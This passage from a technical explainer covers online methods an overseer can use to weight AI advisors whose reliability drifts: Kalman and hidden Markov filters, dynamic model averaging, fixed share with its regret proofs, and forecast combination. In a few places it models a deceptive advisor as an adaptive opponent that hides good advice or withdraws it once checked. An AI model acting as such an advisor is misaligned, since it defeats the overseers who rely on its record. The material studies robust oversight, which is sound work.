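*Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging* (Raftery, Kárný and Ettler, 2010) uses this equivalence to avoid specifying W. It replaces step 1 with R = P/λ, and the gain then settles at exactly 1 − λ. The shortcut matters most when the filter tracks many quantities, such as how an advisor's accuracy depends on a question's subject and length, because W then becomes a matrix that the overseer would find very hard to specify.

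The Kalman filter is particularly useful with partial feedback. When the overseer doesn't consult an advisor, the filter carries out only step 1, so the estimate doesn't change but its uncertainty grows. With the numbers above, the standard deviation of the estimate is normally about 10 points, but it rises to about 19 after 50 rounds without a score. The next result then gets a gain of 0.16, three times the usual one. The overseer can also use the standard deviation to decide which advisor to check.

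Two of the filter's assumptions fit right-or-wrong answers badly. The first is that each outcome is a true value plus bell-shaped noise, with the same variance at every level of accuracy, so the error band for a very good advisor can extend above 100%. *Dynamic Logistic Regression and Dynamic Model Averaging for Binary Classification* (McCormick, Raftery and colleagues, 2012) avoids this by applying the random walk to the logarithm of the odds of success, which can take any value. The second assumption is harder to fix. A random walk with W = 0.0005 makes a sudden fall of 30 points practically impossible, because it is about 13 times the typical movement in a round. The filter eventually follows A down, but it treats the fall as a long series of small steps.

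### Advisors that switch between types

A *hidden Markov model* suits sudden changes better. It assumes that an advisor is one of a few types at any time, each with a known accuracy, and occasionally switches between them. The overseer can't see the type, so it keeps a probability for each. Before every round, it moves a little probability between the types to allow for a switch. After seeing the outcome, it multiplies each type's probability by the chance that an advisor of that type would have produced that result, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

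Suppose an advisor is either good, with 90% accuracy, or poor, with 60%, and switches between the two with probability 0.01 per round. The overseer currently puts the chance that the advisor is poor at 5%. A poor advisor is four times as likely to make a mistake, so one mistake raises that chance to 17%, a second in a row to 47% and a third to 78%. The advisor's expected accuracy then drops from 0.885 to about 0.67, whereas a faded average with a factor of 0.95 would drop only to 0.76. The hidden Markov filter reacts more strongly because it allows only two types, so three straight mistakes are evidence that the advisor is the poor type, with 60% accuracy.

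Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this kind of filter on a program that receives suggestions about what to do next. The suggester has a quality level of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10. At level q, it proposes each action with a probability proportional to exp(q × the action's value). If three actions have values of 5, 4 and 3, a suggester at level 0 picks each a third of the time, one at level 1 picks the best 67% of the time, and one at level 5 almost always picks the best. The program never receives a verified outcome for a suggestion. It infers the suggester's quality by comparing suggestions with its observations and its own calculation of each action's value, so this method requires an overseer that partly understands the task.

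The simulated tasks were Tag, a chase on a grid, and RockSample, in which a rover decides which rocks are worth collecting. The researchers compared a version that assumes the suggester's quality never changes with one that assumes a 5% chance at every step that it switches to one of the other four levels, all equally likely. In the table, the suggester's quality is constant and higher rewards are better.

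| How the program treats suggestions | Tag, quality 1 | Tag, quality 5 | RockSample, quality 1 | RockSample, quality 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | −10.7 | −10.7 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Follows them without judging quality | −13.7 | −3.3 | 12.4 | 27.6 |
| Knows the true quality | −8.0 | −2.8 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Learns quality, assumes no change | −8.0 | −2.8 | 23.6 | 27.8 |
| Learns quality, assumes 5% change | −8.0 | −2.8 | 23.3 | 27.8 |

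A program that learned the suggester's quality did almost as well as one that knew it from the start, and even the poor suggester was useful to a program that judged it correctly. But in RockSample, a program that assumed level 5 when the true level was 1 scored 15.0, when it would have scored 21.6 by ignoring the suggestions. Allowing for changes in quality when none occurred lowered the score by at most 0.3.

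When Asmar and Kochenderfer changed the suggester's quality during the Tag task, the version that allowed for change soon returned to nearly the best achievable performance, even though the suggestions stayed poor. The version that assumed no change acted on bad suggestions for much longer.

The result was less favourable when the program had to ask for suggestions. With unlimited requests and a suggester that proposed actions at random, the version that assumed no change soon stopped asking, averaging 0.33 requests per chase and a reward of −11.3. The version that allowed for change could never rule out that the suggester had improved, so it made 5.75 requests per chase and scored −12.6. Ignoring suggestions would have scored −10.8.

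With only one request per chase, the assumed 5% was too high. A chase lasted about 32 steps, and without new evidence the filter loses about seven-eighths of its information about the suggester's type in that time. Its estimate therefore stayed near 3.6, the average of the five levels, whatever the true quality was. The filter still adapted faster than the version that assumed no change, but both did worse than a program with no suggester while the suggestions were poor.

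These experiments used one simulated suggester, whose quality changed on a schedule. The researchers note that real changes often coincide with identifiable events. An overseer of AI advisors could therefore use a low switching probability in ordinary rounds and a much higher one just after a provider announces an update.

### Forgetting applied to the weights

The filters so far follow each advisor separately, and the overseer then has to turn the estimates into weights. *Dynamic model averaging*, which Raftery and colleagues developed to predict the thickness of metal strip in a rolling mill, updates the weights directly. It treats each forecasting model, or here each advisor, as possibly the best one at the moment, and allows the best one to change. In principle this needs a table of the probabilities of switching from every advisor to every other. Raftery and colleagues replace the table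 with a single number α (alpha), slightly below 1. Onorante and Raftery (2018), in *Dynamic Model Averaging in Large Model Spaces Using Dynamic Occam's Window*, state the update in two lines:

flattened wᵢ = wᵢ^α / Σⱼ wⱼ^α

new wᵢ = flattened wᵢ × Lᵢ / Σⱼ (flattened wⱼ × Lⱼ)

Here Lᵢ is the probability that advisor i gave to what happened. Raising the weights to a power below 1 brings them closer together while preserving their order. With α = 0.95, weights of 0.99 and 0.01 become about 0.987 and 0.013, and after 100 rounds without evidence they would be almost equal.

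With α = 1, the second line is Hedge with the logarithmic score and a learning rate of 1. With α below 1, the logarithm of the ratio between two advisors' weights is still a sum over all past rounds, but the term from t rounds ago is multiplied by αᵗ. Dynamic model averaging is thus Hedge with a fading total loss instead of a lifetime total, and α is the forgetting factor for the weights. For right-or-wrong answers, the overseer can replace Lᵢ with Hedge's exp(−ηℓᵢ). With α = 0.95 and η = 0.5, the expected weight path in our example gives A a weight of about 0.82 at round 100, compared with more than 0.99 under plain Hedge. The weights cross 14 rounds after A's fall, as the faded counts do.

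Raftery and colleagues used a forgetting factor of 0.99 and found that values from 0.97 to 0.995 made little difference. In a simulation with 17 models, they switched the data source from one model to another after 12,000 of about 19,000 samples. The correct model had the highest weight 69% of the time before the switch and 65% afterwards. Less than 1% of the time, the odds favoured the wrong one of these two models by more than 3 to 1.

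The weights can get stuck, however. Yusupova, Pavlidis and Pavlidis (2019), in *Adaptive Dynamic Model Averaging with an Application to House Price Forecasting*, simulated three forecasting models, each of which was correct for 100 rounds in turn. With α = 0.99, the first model kept practically all the weight for all 300 rounds. The weights of the other two had become so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and zero raised to any power is still zero. Even α = 0.9 failed at the second change. The remedy, which Raftery and colleagues had included but some later software left out, is to add a small constant to every weight in the flattening step. A constant of 10⁻²⁰ was enough to let the weights recover, though with α = 0.99 the first model took about 50 rounds to lose noticeable weight. A constant of 0.0003 made the response faster than lowering α to 0.9 did, but the weights also fluctuated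 more in stable periods. (Fixed share, which likewise guarantees every advisor some weight, is mathematically a hidden Markov filter whose hidden state is the identity of the best advisor.)

The problem arose because the third model's forecasts were very narrow, so its logarithmic loss was very large whenever it was wrong. If every mistake adds the same loss and α is 0.95, no advisor's loss can exceed another's by more than the loss from 20 mistakes, so every advisor's weight stays well above zero.

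Like Hedge's weights, the weights in dynamic model averaging measure the advisors only relative to one another, so an overseer who wants to know whether the best advisor is good enough also needs the separate reliability estimates.

### When the assumed drift is wrong

Each of these filters assumes something about drift, and its output doesn't show whether the assumption is correct. Suppose the Kalman filter has seen a long good record for A, but with the drift variance W a hundred times smaller, at 0.000005. The gain settles at about 0.005. Fifty rounds after A falls to 60%, the filter still estimates A's accuracy at 83%, with a standard deviation of only 3 points, so it is both slow and badly overconfident. The estimate's variance P depends on W, V and the number of results but not on the results themselves, so even a long run of unexpected mistakes doesn't raise it.

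When W = 0, the filter responds less and less to new results. Its gain after n results is about 1/n, so the thousandth result moves the estimate by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Lifetime accuracy and plain Hedge have the same defect.

If W is instead a hundred times larger, at 0.05, the gain is 0.4, and a single mistake takes B's estimate from 75% to 45%. Even if B's true accuracy never changes, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 22 points, so an overseer who follows it will keep moving weight in response to chance. Catania and Nonejad (2016), in *Dynamic Model Averaging for Practitioners in Economics and Finance*, describe the same trade-off in economic forecasting, where assuming too little change makes forecasts rigid and assuming too much makes them volatile. Onorante and Raftery found that letting each model's coefficients drift, in addition to the weights, made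 their estimates of euro area economic growth overreact to the financial crisis.

How much harm each error does depends on the situation. In the suggester experiments, assuming too much change did almost no harm when suggestions arrived at every step, but it hurt performance when each one had to be requested from a suggester that wasn't worth asking. An overseer who receives all advisors' scores automatically can therefore forget old scores faster than one who must spend resources on each check.

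### Learning the forgetting factor

The overseer can also use the outcomes to choose the factor. One method is to run the filter with several factors, such as 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 and 1, and weight each version by the probability it assigned to the actual outcomes. Catania and Nonejad's software does this for economic forecasts.

While an advisor's accuracy is constant, right-or-wrong outcomes contain little information about the factor. A filter with a factor of 0.95 then has an expected logarithmic loss only about 0.01 per round higher than one with 0.99, so it takes about 220 rounds for the evidence to favour the slower filter by 10 to 1. After a fall in accuracy as large as A's, the evidence can favour the faster filter by 10 to 1 in about 20 rounds.

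But a grid that never discounts its evidence may not be able to use this. After 1,000 quiet rounds, the odds in favour of 0.99 are about 30,000 to 1, and A's fall probably wouldn't produce enough evidence to reverse them. Yusupova and colleagues object that the grid assumes the best factor never changes. Hedge makes much the same assumption about the best advisor.

McCormick and colleagues instead choose each round between no forgetting and a fixed amount of forgetting, taking whichever made the latest outcome more probable. The size of the fixed amount hardly affected their results, because the method forgets more often when that amount is small. In one simulation, its average Brier score was 0.12, compared with 0.14 for a model that assumed no change. When an advisor is usually right, the method tends to forget after a mistake and keep the record after a success, so each choice is noisy.

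Yusupova and colleagues adjust the factor after each forecast. Their program calculates whether a slightly higher or lower factor would have reduced the squared error, then moves the factor a little in that direction. In simulations, the factor rose towards 1 while nothing changed. It dropped below 0.9 in some runs after a large sudden change and to about 0.95 after smaller ones, then climbed back. When the data drifted at a constant rate corresponding to a factor of 0.95, 0.97 or 0.99, the median estimate soon came within 0.01 of the correct value. These tests used continuous measurements, which carry more information than right-or-wrong scores, so an overseer who sees only those scores should expect slower and noisier adjustment.

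With partial feedback, the forgetting factor also affects how often a bandit rule checks its less favoured advisors, so Taberner-Miller recommends choosing it together with the size of the uncertainty bonus.

An overseer that is a language model may already have a forgetting factor. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) tested how models update their predictions as probabilities change, and found that the models consistently discount past evidence, like a filter with a factor below 1. If such an overseer reads a record that already gives old results less weight, it may discount them a second time. Ordinary code can compute the reliability estimates instead, with a factor that the overseer's designers have chosen and can inspect.

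## Setting weights with guarantees that hold for any sequence

Every filter depends on an assumption about how the advisors' reliability drifts, and the overseer often has little basis for choosing that assumption. Rules with worst-case guarantees don't need one.

### What the guarantee covers

For every possible sequence of losses between 0 and 1, the overseer's total loss is guaranteed to be at most the benchmark's total plus a number that the overseer can calculate in advance. The benchmark here is the best sequence of advisors with at most S switches, so the guarantee limits tracking regret. The proof doesn't rely on the losses being random, so the guarantee holds whether they result from a provider's update, a change in the questions or an opponent trying to defeat the rule. Neither the guarantee nor the weights show whether the best advisor is good enough.

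For right-or-wrong answers, the guarantee applies to an overseer who picks one advisor at random, using the weights as probabilities, but not to one who takes a weighted vote. If two advisors always disagree, an opponent who knows the rule can work out which way the vote will go and make the other answer correct. The overseer is then wrong in every round, although one of the advisors is wrong in at most half of them.

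Theorists distinguish two kinds of opponent. An *oblivious* opponent fixes all the losses before the first round. An *adaptive* one chooses each round's losses after seeing which advisors the overseer followed earlier. A provider's update schedule resembles the former, and a deceptive advisor the latter. Asi, Raman and Saha (2025), in *Tracking the Best Expert Privately*, note that the best achievable tracking regret is of the same order against both if the overseer sees every advisor's loss and has no privacy constraint. (Against an adaptive opponent, though, regret ignores how the losses would have differed if the overseer had set other weights.)

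### Fixed share, line by line

Hedge has no useful guarantee of this kind, because an advisor with a bad enough record loses practically all its weight and needs a very long time to regain it. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solved the problem with a rule called *fixed share*, which adds one step to Hedge. It has two settings, the learning rate η and a share rate σ (sigma) between 0 and 1. With K advisors, the overseer

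1. starts by giving each advisor a weight of 1/K;
2. uses the current weights to answer the question;
3. sees every advisor's loss, multiplies each weight by exp(−ηℓᵢ) and rescales the weights to sum to one, as in Hedge;
4. takes a fraction σ of all the weight and divides it equally: new wᵢ = (1 − σ)wᵢ + σ/K;
5. returns to step 2.

With σ = 0 this is Hedge, and with σ = 1 the advisors have equal weights in every round.

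Suppose there are two advisors, A and B, and that σ = 0.1 and η = 0.693. Each mistake then halves an advisor's weight before rescaling. A is right and B is wrong in the first two rounds, and the reverse is true in the third.

| Round | Who is right | A's weight before | After step 3 | After step 4 | A's weight under Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.650 | 0.667 |
| 2 | A | 0.650 | 0.788 | 0.759 | 0.800 |
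| 3 | B | 0.759 | 0.612 | 0.601 | 0.667 |

The difference is small at first but grows with the length of the record. If A is right and B wrong for 100 rounds, Hedge leaves B with a weight of less than 10⁻³⁰. A would then have to be wrong, and B right, for another 100 rounds before their weights were equal. Under fixed share, B's weight settles at about 0.095 and exceeds A's after three such rounds.

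### Why the guarantee holds

The proof treats fixed share as Hedge applied to whole sequences of advisors. A sequence assigns one advisor to each round, for example A for 100 rounds and then B. With two advisors and 200 rounds, there are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ sequences. The overseer would give each sequence a starting weight and, after every round, multiply it by exp(−η × the loss of that round's advisor in the sequence).

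Each sequence of advisors starts with a weight equal to its probability under a random process. The process picks the first advisor uniformly at random from all K. In each later round, it keeps the same advisor with probability 1 − σ and otherwise draws one uniformly at random from all K, possibly the same one again. Sequences with few switches therefore start with much more weight than sequences with many.

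To answer a question, the overseer needs only the total weight of the sequences that name each advisor in that round. It can update these totals without listing the sequences. All sequences that name A in a round have the same loss in that round, so step 3 shrinks their total by a single factor. Step 4 then divides each total between sequences that keep the same advisor and sequences that draw again. The K totals are therefore exactly the weights of fixed share. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (Hu, 2026) gives this argument for a more general rule, in which the share rate and the division of the shared weight can change from round to round.

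The bound takes three more steps. A standard inequality, due to Wassily Hoeffding, limits the overseer's expected loss in one round to

−(1/η) ln(Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−ηℓᵢ)) + η/8.

The sum in brackets is the fraction of the total weight that survives the round. Multiplying these fractions over all T rounds gives the weight that survives to the end. This can't be less than the surviving weight of any one sequence, which is its starting weight times exp(−η × its total loss). Taking logarithms gives

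overseer's loss ≤ sequence's loss + (1/η) ln(1/starting weight) + ηT/8.

A sequence with S switches has a starting weight of at least (1/K)(σ/K)^S (1 − σ)^(T−1−S). The tracking regret is therefore at most

(1/η) [ln K + S ln(K/σ) + (T − 1 − S) ln(1/(1 − σ))] + ηT/8.

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, prove this bound with exactly these constants. The terms in square brackets are the costs of finding the first advisor, of making S switches and of staying put in the remaining rounds. The last term is the cost of reacting to individual results. If C stands for everything in the square brackets, the best learning rate is √(8C/T), and the bound becomes √(CT/2). With σ set to S/(T − 1), it is of the order of

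√(S T log(KT/S)),

where S is the number of switches (at least one), T the number of rounds and K the number of advisors. Since this grows more slowly than T, the extra loss per round approaches zero in a long run with few switches.

### How much the guarantee is worth

In the running example, advisor A's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% halfway through, while advisor B's stays at 75%. The table applies the bound to the original 200 rounds and to a run 100 times as long. The last row uses Hedge's guarantee, which limits the regret against the best single advisor to √(T ln K / 2).

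| Expected mistakes | 200 rounds | 20,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Following A or B throughout | 50 | 5,000 |
| Switching from A to B at the right moment | 35 | 3,500 |
| Extra mistakes that fixed share's guarantee allows | 28 | 351 |
| Upper limit for fixed share | 63 | 3,851 |
| Upper limit for Hedge | 58 | 5,083 |

Over 200 rounds, a perfectly timed switch prevents 15 mistakes, but the guarantee allows 28 extra ones. An overseer could do better by picking either advisor and ignoring the results. Over 20,000 rounds, the switch prevents 1,500 mistakes and the guarantee allows only 351 extra. In this example, the two numbers are equal at about 810 rounds.

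The constants matter at this scale. A simpler bound in the same paper by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues gives 35 and 467 instead of 28 and 351. Herbster and Warmuth's original rule gives the shared weight only to the other advisors. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) explains that each switch then contributes ln(K − 1) instead of ln K. This lowers the 28 to about 26. If the best sequence has a small total loss L, another bound by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues grows with √L instead of √T. It allows about 287 extra mistakes over 20,000 rounds, but the overseer has to know L roughly in advance to choose the settings.

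These limits are for the worst possible sequence, and the example is much easier. With the settings that minimise the 200-round bound (η = 0.55 and σ = 0.005), B's weight passes A's about 35 rounds after the fall if mistakes occur at exactly their expected rates. The overseer makes about 42 mistakes, only 7 more than with perfect switching. Chance variation would add to this, but the rule is likely to help even in runs where its guarantee is too weak to be useful.

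Preparing for a switch weakens the guarantee if no switch happens. With the same settings, fixed share is guaranteed to make at most 17 more mistakes than the best single advisor over 200 rounds, compared with 8 for Hedge. Over 20,000 rounds, again with the settings for one switch, the limits are about 199 and 83.

### The same computation as a filter

*Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2008) shows that with the logarithmic score and η = 1, fixed share is the forward algorithm, the hidden Markov update described earlier. Here the hidden state is the advisor whose forecast gives the true probability in the current round.

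Step 3 is then Bayes' rule, as it is for Hedge. In the earlier example with forecasts of 0.9 from A and 0.6 from B, it changed equal weights to 0.6 and 0.4. With σ = 0.1, step 4 gives A

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.59.

In the hidden Markov model, A will be the right advisor in the next round if it is the right one in this round and stays so (probability 0.6 × 0.95), or if B is the right one in this round and A replaces it (0.4 × 0.05). The sum is also 0.59.

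The guarantee is much stronger under this score. The loss of the weighted average forecast is exactly the negative logarithm of the surviving fraction of weight, so the proof doesn't need Hoeffding's inequality and the term ηT/8 disappears. Only C remains, which is 7.7 for 200 rounds and 12.3 for 20,000. Suppose A always gives its answers a probability of 0.9, even after its accuracy falls, and B always gives its answers 0.75. Over 200 rounds, the expected logarithmic loss is 130.9 for A, 112.5 for B and 88.7 for a perfectly timed switch. Fixed share's loss can exceed that of the perfectly timed switch by at most 7.7, so its expected loss is at most 96.4, well below that of either advisor.

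The disappointing result for 200 rounds therefore came partly from scoring only right and wrong. Scoring probabilities provides more information, because an advisor that is wrong at 90% confidence loses far more than one that is wrong at 75%. The advantage would shrink if A recognised its own decline. If A lowered its stated probability to 0.6 after the fall, following it throughout would give a loss of 99.8, and a perfect switch would save only 11.1.

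If the overseer reads the rule as a filter, each weight is the probability that an advisor is currently the best one to follow, and the share rate σ determines how often the overseer expects the best advisor to change. The overseer can also use other algorithms for hidden Markov models, such as the one that estimates from a finished record when the best advisor changed.

The guarantee holds even if the model is false, as it usually is. Koolen and de Rooij point out that advisors only predict the outcomes and don't generate them, so there may be no true sequence of advisors to find. The guarantee also shows how much the overseer can lose by choosing σ badly, which a filter's output does not.

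### Choosing the share rate

The best σ depends on the number of switches, which the overseer doesn't know. In the 200-round example with right-or-wrong scores, a σ ten times too small raises the guaranteed limit on extra mistakes from 28 to 30, and a σ ten times too large raises it to 38, if the overseer adjusts η each time. An overseer who is unsure should therefore choose a low σ, at least when switches are this rare.

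Measured rates of change can suggest a starting value for σ. An overseer with five advisors and ten questions a day would see about four changes a year (3,650 rounds) at the rate of API changes that Chauvin and colleagues measured. If each change altered which advisor was best, σ should be about 0.001. The guarantee would then allow about 268 extra mistakes a year, or 7 percentage points of accuracy, so the overseer can be sure of a benefit only if well-timed switches would improve accuracy by more than 7 points.

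Several methods avoid the choice of σ:

- *Universal share* averages over all possible share rates and gives more weight to those that have worked well. Under the logarithmic score, Koolen and de Rooij put its extra loss at no more than 1 + ½ log₂ T bits relative to the best fixed rate. That is 4.8 bits for 200 rounds, or 3.3 in the natural logarithms used above. Its running time grows with the square of the number of rounds.
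- Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms*, shows that learning the rate costs no more than estimating the bias of a coin. The method stores a number for every advisor and round.
- The overseer can let σ shrink, for example by using 1/(t + 1) after round t. From Hu's general bound, one switch after round 100 of 200 then costs 11.3 under the logarithmic score, compared with 7.7 for an overseer who knew the right rate. This needs no more computation than fixed share.

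For losses between 0 and 1, the learning rate η also needs tuning. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove a bound for a version in which both η and σ shrink over time. Shrinking both keeps total regret low when changes become rarer. If changes continue at a steady rate, shrinking η and σ makes the overseer respond more and more slowly, so a constant σ near that rate is better.

### A guarantee for every stretch of rounds

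A low total can hide a bad month. *Interval regret*, which theorists usually call adaptive regret, is the overseer's loss in a run of consecutive rounds minus that of the best single advisor in the same rounds, taken over the worst such run. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that fixed share, tuned for intervals of up to τ rounds, keeps this below

√((τ/2) ln(e K τ)),

where e is about 2.718. The reason is that step 4 leaves every advisor with a weight of at least σ/K. Whichever advisor is best in an interval, it never has to recover from a smaller weight than that, however bad its earlier record.

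With two advisors, the bound is about 18 mistakes for any 100 consecutive rounds and 66 for any 1,000. In the running example, the advisors differ by 15 expected mistakes per 100 rounds, so the guarantee is useful over 1,000 rounds but not over 100.

Interval guarantees also remove the need to know the number of switches. A sequence with S switches consists of S + 1 intervals with one advisor each, so its tracking regret is at most S + 1 times the interval regret. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan, 2026) uses this argument with the Follow-the-Leading-History method, which repeatedly starts new copies of a basic learning rule and weights them by how well they do. Each copy has no memory of rounds before it started, so one started just after a change has no outdated evidence to overcome. The method needs only about log T copies at a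 time, but the guarantee the paper uses requires a score for which averaging forecasts is especially effective, such as the logarithmic or Brier score.

### Returning to advisors that were good before

Fixed share divides the shared weight equally, so it treats an advisor that was best last month like one that has never done well. This wastes information when the best advisor keeps switching within a small group, for instance because tax and medical questions arrive in alternating batches. Yoav Freund asked whether a rule could take advantage of earlier advisors becoming best again, and Bousquet and Warmuth (2002) found one in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*.

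They change step 4 so that the overseer divides the shared weight in proportion to the advisors' weights in earlier rounds, rather than equally. The simplest version uses the plain average of all past weights, so the overseer stores only one extra number per advisor. Another version counts recent weights more, giving the weights from d rounds ago a share proportional to 1/d.

Suppose there are 50 advisors, σ is 0.01, and one advisor held nearly all the weight during a third of the past rounds. Fixed share gives that advisor back 0.0002 of the weight each round, while the plain average gives back about 0.0033, roughly 17 times as much. If the advisor becomes the best again by 15 percentage points and η is 0.5, it regains the lead roughly 37 rounds sooner with the plain average.

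The guarantee improves less than this suggests. Assos and colleagues divide the unavoidable cost under the logarithmic score into three parts, for S switches among m good advisors:

m log(K/m) + S log m + S log(T/S).

These terms cover identifying the group, choosing within it at each switch and locating the switches in time. Under fixed share, each switch adds log K to the bound instead of log m, but Bousquet and Warmuth's bound includes the term for locating the switches twice. The new rule therefore has the better guarantee only if K/m is larger than about T/S, the average number of rounds between switches. With a switch every 100 rounds and three good advisors, that requires more than 300 advisors. An overseer with five models gets no better guarantee, although the rule may still work better in practice. An overseer who treats every combination of model, prompt and settings as a separate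 advisor could easily have more than 300.

Assos and colleagues also show that the idea doesn't extend efficiently from a list of advisors to a continuous range of decisions, such as the settings of a model with d adjustable numbers. The overseer could approximate the range with a list and apply Bousquet and Warmuth's rule, for a regret of order md + S, but the length of the list would grow exponentially with d. If a standard conjecture about finding hidden patterns in random networks is true, every fast algorithm has a regret of roughly S√d or more in some cases, even when the best sequence alternates between only two decisions.

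All the rules described so far assume full feedback, because step 3 uses every advisor's loss.

### Learning when and where to share

Hu replaces the fixed share rate and the equal division with a small neural network. After each round, the network uses the advisors' recent losses to set how much weight is shared and which advisors receive it. It trains on past records for which a program has computed the best sequence of advisors in hindsight, and learns to predict when that sequence will switch and to which advisor. The method also requires full feedback.

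A switch to advisor j adds −ln σₜ − ln qₜ(j) to the bound, where σₜ is the share rate in that round and qₜ(j) is the fraction of the shared weight that goes to j. Dividing the shared weight equally among all K advisors makes the second term ln K. A network that sends half the shared weight to j reduces that term to ln 2.

Hu tested the method on seven kinds of simulated data, with 32 advisors and 600 rounds. When the best advisor changed suddenly, the average tracking regret was 25.7 for Hedge, 19.6 for fixed share and 18.9 for the network, so most of the improvement came from sharing weight at all rather than from learning how to share it. The network's advantage over fixed share grew with the number of advisors, from about 2% with 64 to 6% with 1,024. On records of household electricity use, the network's regret was less than half that of fixed share, but this comparison was a single run,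 and a hand-designed adaptive rule achieved most of the same improvement.

With five advisors, ln K is only 1.6, so even a perfect choice of recipient can't reduce the penalty for a switch by more than that. Learning also introduces a risk, because Hu's method sets no lower limit on the share rate, although it always sends a little of the shared weight to every advisor. A network that assigns almost no probability to a change can make σₜ almost zero, and if a change does come, the penalty includes −ln σₜ, which is then very large. An overseer who uses such a network should set a minimum share rate.

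### When the opponent reacts

Some constraints, such as privacy, make adaptive opponents much more dangerous than oblivious ones. A hospital that scores advisors on patients' outcomes may not want its choice of advisor to reveal anything about a particular patient. *Differential privacy* formalizes this requirement by limiting how much a change in one round's data can alter the probability of any sequence of choices. A smaller parameter ε (epsilon) means stricter privacy.

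Asi and colleagues study tracking under this constraint, with full feedback and a known limit S on the number of switches. Against an oblivious opponent, their method's regret grows more slowly than T even when ε is as small as √(S/T). Against an adaptive opponent, they prove that every private rule with ε at or below that threshold has regret proportional to T, so its average extra loss per round does not shrink to zero. Low regret is possible again above the threshold. With four switches in 10,000 rounds, the threshold is about 0.02, apart from constants. This is very strict privacy, since changing one patient's data could change the probability of any sequence of choices by only about 2%.

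Li and Ye (2026), in *Private Online Prediction from Experts with Small Losses*, find a similar contrast for regret against the best single advisor. When that advisor's total loss L is small, a private rule can keep regret to about √L against an oblivious opponent, but it cannot avoid regret of about √T against an adaptive one, even when L is zero.

Partial feedback has a similar effect and affects more overseers. The best achievable regret is then about √(KT) against the best single advisor and about √(SKT) against the best sequence, where S now counts the stable periods. Known rules achieve each bound separately. In *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*, Qian and Wei (2026) prove that no single rule can achieve both against an adaptive opponent, strengthening a 2021 result by Teodor Marinov and Julian Zimmert.

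The proof uses two advisors. The safe one has a loss of ½ in every round. The other normally has a loss of 1, but the opponent sometimes lowers it to 0 for a stretch when the overseer is unlikely to check. As soon as the overseer consults this advisor and notices the improvement, the opponent raises its loss to 1 again. If the overseer seldom checks, it misses long stretches of good advice, so its tracking regret is high. If it checks often, the checks add to its loss and gain it almost nothing, so it does worse than it would by always following the safe advisor.

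The product of the tracking regret and the regret against the safe advisor is at least of order ST. Ignoring constants, with T = 10,000 rounds and S = 100, an overseer that keeps its regret against the safe advisor near 100 may have a tracking regret near 10,000, the worst possible. If it aims for a tracking regret of 1,000, its regret against the safe advisor may also be 1,000.

An oblivious opponent can't withdraw good advice when the overseer discovers it. The overseer therefore benefits from each improvement it finds, and these gains offset the losses from checking. Qian and Wei use this to build a rule that achieves both regret bounds up to logarithmic factors if the overseer knows S and sees the consulted advisor's exact loss. Most overseers of AI systems have neither advantage, and whether a rule can achieve both bounds without them is still open.

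## When equal weights beat learned weights

The filters and the rules with guarantees learn weights from the advisors' records. Economists have weighted forecasters by past accuracy for more than fifty years, but a plain average of their forecasts has often done as well or better.

Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, even when the overseer doesn't know which advisor is better. In the earlier 200-round example, where A always claimed 90% confidence and B 75%, following B throughout gave an expected logarithmic loss of 112.5. If their errors are independent, the plain average of the two forecasts has an expected loss of 96.3. That is almost equal to the upper limit of 96.4 for fixed share, even though the plain average never changes its weights.

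The benefit depends on averaging the probabilities. An overseer who instead picks one of the two advisors at random each round can expect 50 mistakes, the same as from following either one throughout. A bad enough advisor can also make the average worse than the other advisor alone. If A had been right only 60% of the time from the start and still claimed 90%, the average would have lost 120.1, more than B.

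### What economists found

In 1969 John Bates and Clive Granger proposed choosing the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error. For two forecasters whose errors average zero, the optimal weight on the first is

w* = (σ₂² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂),

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of their errors and σ₁₂ is the covariance, which measures how far they err together. If the errors are independent, σ₁₂ is zero and each forecaster's weight is proportional to one divided by its error variance. With the true variances and covariance, the combination can never do worse than the better forecaster or the plain average. In practice the overseer has to estimate them.

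*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews the half-century of work that followed and concludes that simple combinations are hard to beat. In the first of Spyros Makridakis's forecasting competitions, which covered 1,001 data series, the plain average outperformed the individual forecasting methods. In the fourth, held in 2018, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth overall for point forecasts.

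James Stock and Mark Watson (2004) compared many ways of combining forecasts of output growth in seven developed countries. They used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 and built a simple forecasting model from each of up to 73 economic indicators per country. The plain average was among the best methods, along with others that adapted little to the data, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015). Stock and Watson called this the *forecast combination puzzle* because methods that use more information should do better.

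Surveys of human experts give similar results. The European Central Bank asks more than a hundred forecasters every quarter about growth, inflation and unemployment in the euro area. In 2013, Véronique Genre and colleagues tested alternatives to the plain average of these forecasts, including weights based on past performance, estimated optimal weights and trimmed averages. Few beat the plain average on growth and unemployment, according to Wang and colleagues' review. Some gave promising results, but Qian and colleagues note that the improvement became unclear once the test included the financial crisis.

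Learned weights have also done well. Thompson, Qian and Vasnev (2022) point out in *Flexible global forecast combinations* that the second-place method in the 2018 competition used learned weights to combine a handful of standard models. Its designers trained it on thousands of data series, far more evidence than a central bank has about its forecasters or most overseers have about their advisors.

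### What it costs to learn the weights

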